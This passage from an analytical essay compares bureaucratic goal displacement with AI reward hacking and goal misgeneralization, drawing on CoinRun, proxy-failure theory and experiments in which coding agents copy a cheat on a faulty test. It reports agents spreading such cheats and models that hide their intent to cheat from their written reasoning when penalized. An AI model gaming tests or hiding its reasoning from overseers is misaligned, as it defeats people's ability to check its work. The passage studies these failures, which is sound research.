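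The experiments are large, and they are good evidence of cause and effect because Vaid changed one thing at a time. Their main weakness is their narrow scope. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. They show how easily cheating can spread among agents once it has started, but not how often it starts in ordinary use.

### Proxy failure and the five-point comparison

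Several authors have argued that organizations and AI systems share a problem. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) call it proxy failure. In their account, a "regulator" with a goal uses a proxy to reward or select "agents". Pressure builds for the proxy to drift away from the goal if the agents' success depends on the proxy and it can be raised in ways that do not serve the goal. Their table of examples includes Merton's goal displacement, school tests, body counts in Vietnam, AI systems and animal courtship signals.

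They also explain why regulators usually rely on a proxy. A regulator often cannot observe the goal directly, cannot foresee all the effects of what it rewards, and has to rank its options on one scale to choose consistently. The Pentagon's readiness ratings reflect all three limits.

The theory describes reward hacking well but fits Merton's officials only loosely, since nobody used an indicator to score those who turned down Bernt Balchen. John and colleagues also define their terms so broadly that, in their AI examples, the agents are the possible strategies or outcomes among which training selects, rather than the whole AI system. This describes training well, and it means that the theory does not require intention or awareness, as John and colleagues stress. But it also means that we cannot use the theory to determine whether people in an organization were gaming the measure, had internalized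 it or had lost sight of the goal, so a closer comparison has to look at more than the shared pattern.

People in an organization may come to pursue a proxy because they are rewarded for it, because they take pride in following rules, or because they lack time to think about anything else. In reinforcement learning, a system comes to pursue a proxy because training strengthens whatever behavior preceded a high score. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that something like internalization could follow, which they call intrinsification. Their example is money, which people first want for what it buys. Many come to want it for itself because having it so often comes before something pleasant. An AI system that keeps learning might likewise come to seek a condition that had regularly accompanied success.

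They describe this part of their argument as speculative, and it applies only to systems that keep changing after their first training, which Vaid's agents did not do. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on the next problem, but most of this difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over, so most of it came from the conversation, not the model. The key-collecting program is better evidence that training can turn a means into something a system pursues, but it does not show the change from one to the other that intrinsification requires.

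In a commentary on John and colleagues' article, the psychiatrist George Ainslie adds that a proxy that makes a good story can become a goal in its own right, because people find the belief rewarding. This explanation seems to fit the Tennessee Valley Authority's pride in its "grass roots" method, but it has no obvious counterpart in CoinRun.

The missile officers who shared test answers knew what the tests were for, whereas the CoinRun program probably never represented its intended goal, reaching the coin. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) examined the internal state of a program of this kind and found signs that it did not represent the coin at all.

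Language models are harder to place. Vaid's agents had the rule in their instructions, and some wrote that past records suggested the cheat was acceptable. That resembles a person giving an excuse, but Vaid warns that written reasoning can omit what caused a model's behavior. Even concealment is weaker evidence in a model than in a person. Vaid cites an experiment in which trainers penalized models for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, and under strong pressure the models kept cheating while their written reasoning hid it. An officer who deletes text messages presumably knows why, whereas training that penalized visible cheating could by itself have led the models to cheat in hidden ways.

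Officials can displace a goal with a rule or routine that nobody measures, but reward hacking, by definition, needs a score. Goal misgeneralization also needs a score during training, though it can occur even when that score is perfectly accurate. The score does not have to exist separately, where someone could inspect it. Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's choices between answers, without building a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that quality under these methods follows the same kind of curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning.

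In unusual cases, Merton's officials and the CoinRun program both did what had worked before. The officials at least noticed that Little America raised a question and gave a reason for their answer, while the program had no step for detecting such a question.

Designers may not know in advance which goal they have taught. Langosco and colleagues trained a program to go to a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time. Neither choice was clearly right, because the target in training had always been both yellow and a line. A new employee could have asked which feature mattered, and language models can now do something similar, as Claude Opus 5.5 did when it reported the faulty test.

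Developers can fix many errors that a manager cannot. They can change the score, add training levels with the coin somewhere else, and retrain the program from scratch. They can also collect fresh human judgments during training, and Gao and colleagues calculate that this should raise the true score a model reaches. Commanders in the nuclear force, by contrast, kept checking medical files the old way after the Pentagon had relaxed the rules.

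But developers first have to notice the error, and a score may not reveal it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes tests in which training on a visible reward reliably raised that reward, while safety performance that the reward did not measure failed to improve and sometimes got worse. The system's internal state may also reveal the error too late. Trinh and Nguyen let the CoinRun program request help from a supervisor, which improved its results. But when the program's internal state triggered the requests, they came only after it had already gone wrong. Merton thought officials were similarly slow to realize that a rule had stopped serving its purpose.

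A warning from another agent can reduce cheating if it comes early. In Vaid's teams, a chat message from an honest agent that named the faulty test and the rule cut the number of cheating agents from 54 of 84 to 18. But when the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82 percent cheated despite the warning. John and colleagues argue that a proxy drifts less when outside pressure also acts on the regulator, as when a firm with bad indicators loses customers. Armed forces in peacetime face little of this pressure. AI developers face more, but only over failures that customers can see.

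### Objections to the comparison

Employees bring their own interests and values to an organization. They want promotion, fear disgrace, care about clients or take pride in a craft, and much of what earlier writers called goal displacement comes from a conflict between these motives and the organization's goal. The boat program had no interests of its own before training began. It was also not gaming, if gaming means raising an indicator while knowing that the goal is not served.

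This is a good reason not to explain the boat program in the same terms as the officers at Malmstrom. It is a weaker objection to the comparison with attention substitution, which does not depend on private interests. Dearborn and Simon's sales executives had nothing to gain from naming sales as a company's main problem. And language models, unlike the boat program, learn from enormous amounts of human writing before reinforcement learning, including what people think of cheats. Jose and Stastny's results suggest that associations from this earlier training can shape what a model learns from cheating more than the model's stated opinions do.

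Another objection is that training an AI system differs from managing people. An office can reward, persuade or threaten an official, who then decides what to do. Training changes the parameters that produce the behavior, without consent, which makes it closer to breeding than to management. Organizations also practice some selection. The Air Force promoted missile officers with high scores, which changed who became an instructor. But promotion chooses among existing people without altering their minds.

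The objection does not apply to Vaid's main result, because the agents' parameters never changed. A label in a shared file was enough to make agents that seldom cheated do so nearly always. New missile officers at Malmstrom were in a similar position when they found that colleagues helped one another with tests. Where the objection does apply, researchers have the advantage that they can train the same model several times from the same starting point and change one sentence in its instructions, a controlled test that nobody could run on the Tennessee Valley Authority.

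The deepest disagreement is about whether these systems have goals at all. "Run to the right" may be only an observer's summary of what a program does. Langosco and colleagues tried to settle this by comparing two explanations of a program's path through a simple maze, one in which it steers toward a destination and one in which it follows fixed instructions that need not lead anywhere. The comparison gave a probability of more than 99.9 percent that a program was goal-directed if it steered to where the goal used to be, and about 7 percent if it got stuck when it started from a new place.

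The test is useful because it shows that the two failures are different, but it does not show that the program wants anything, and Langosco and colleagues admit that the calculation quickly becomes impossible for large systems. Jonathan Bartlett, in another commentary on John and colleagues, asks for an objective way to identify a system's purposes. He favors a rule from the philosophers Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich, under which a process has a goal only if it takes energy and helps the system maintain itself. By this rule a living cell has goals, but the CoinRun program does not, because reaching the end of a level does not help keep the program running.

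One program may have more than one goal, even in a loose sense of the word. The CoinRun program consisted of an "actor", which chose the moves, and a "critic", which estimated how many points were still to come. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of each level passable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept running right and went through it in all 114 trials. The two parts were tracking different substitutes for the coin.

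Researchers can avoid this dispute by using Perrow's idea of an operative goal, which they can look for in a program's decisions, as he did in a hospital's, without assuming that the program has a mind. It is then reasonable to say that the CoinRun program's operative goal was to reach the end of the level, because it did so when the coin was somewhere else. For hospitals and programs alike, a pattern of decisions can show that a proxy has replaced the intended goal, but not whether anyone or anything values the proxy for its own sake.
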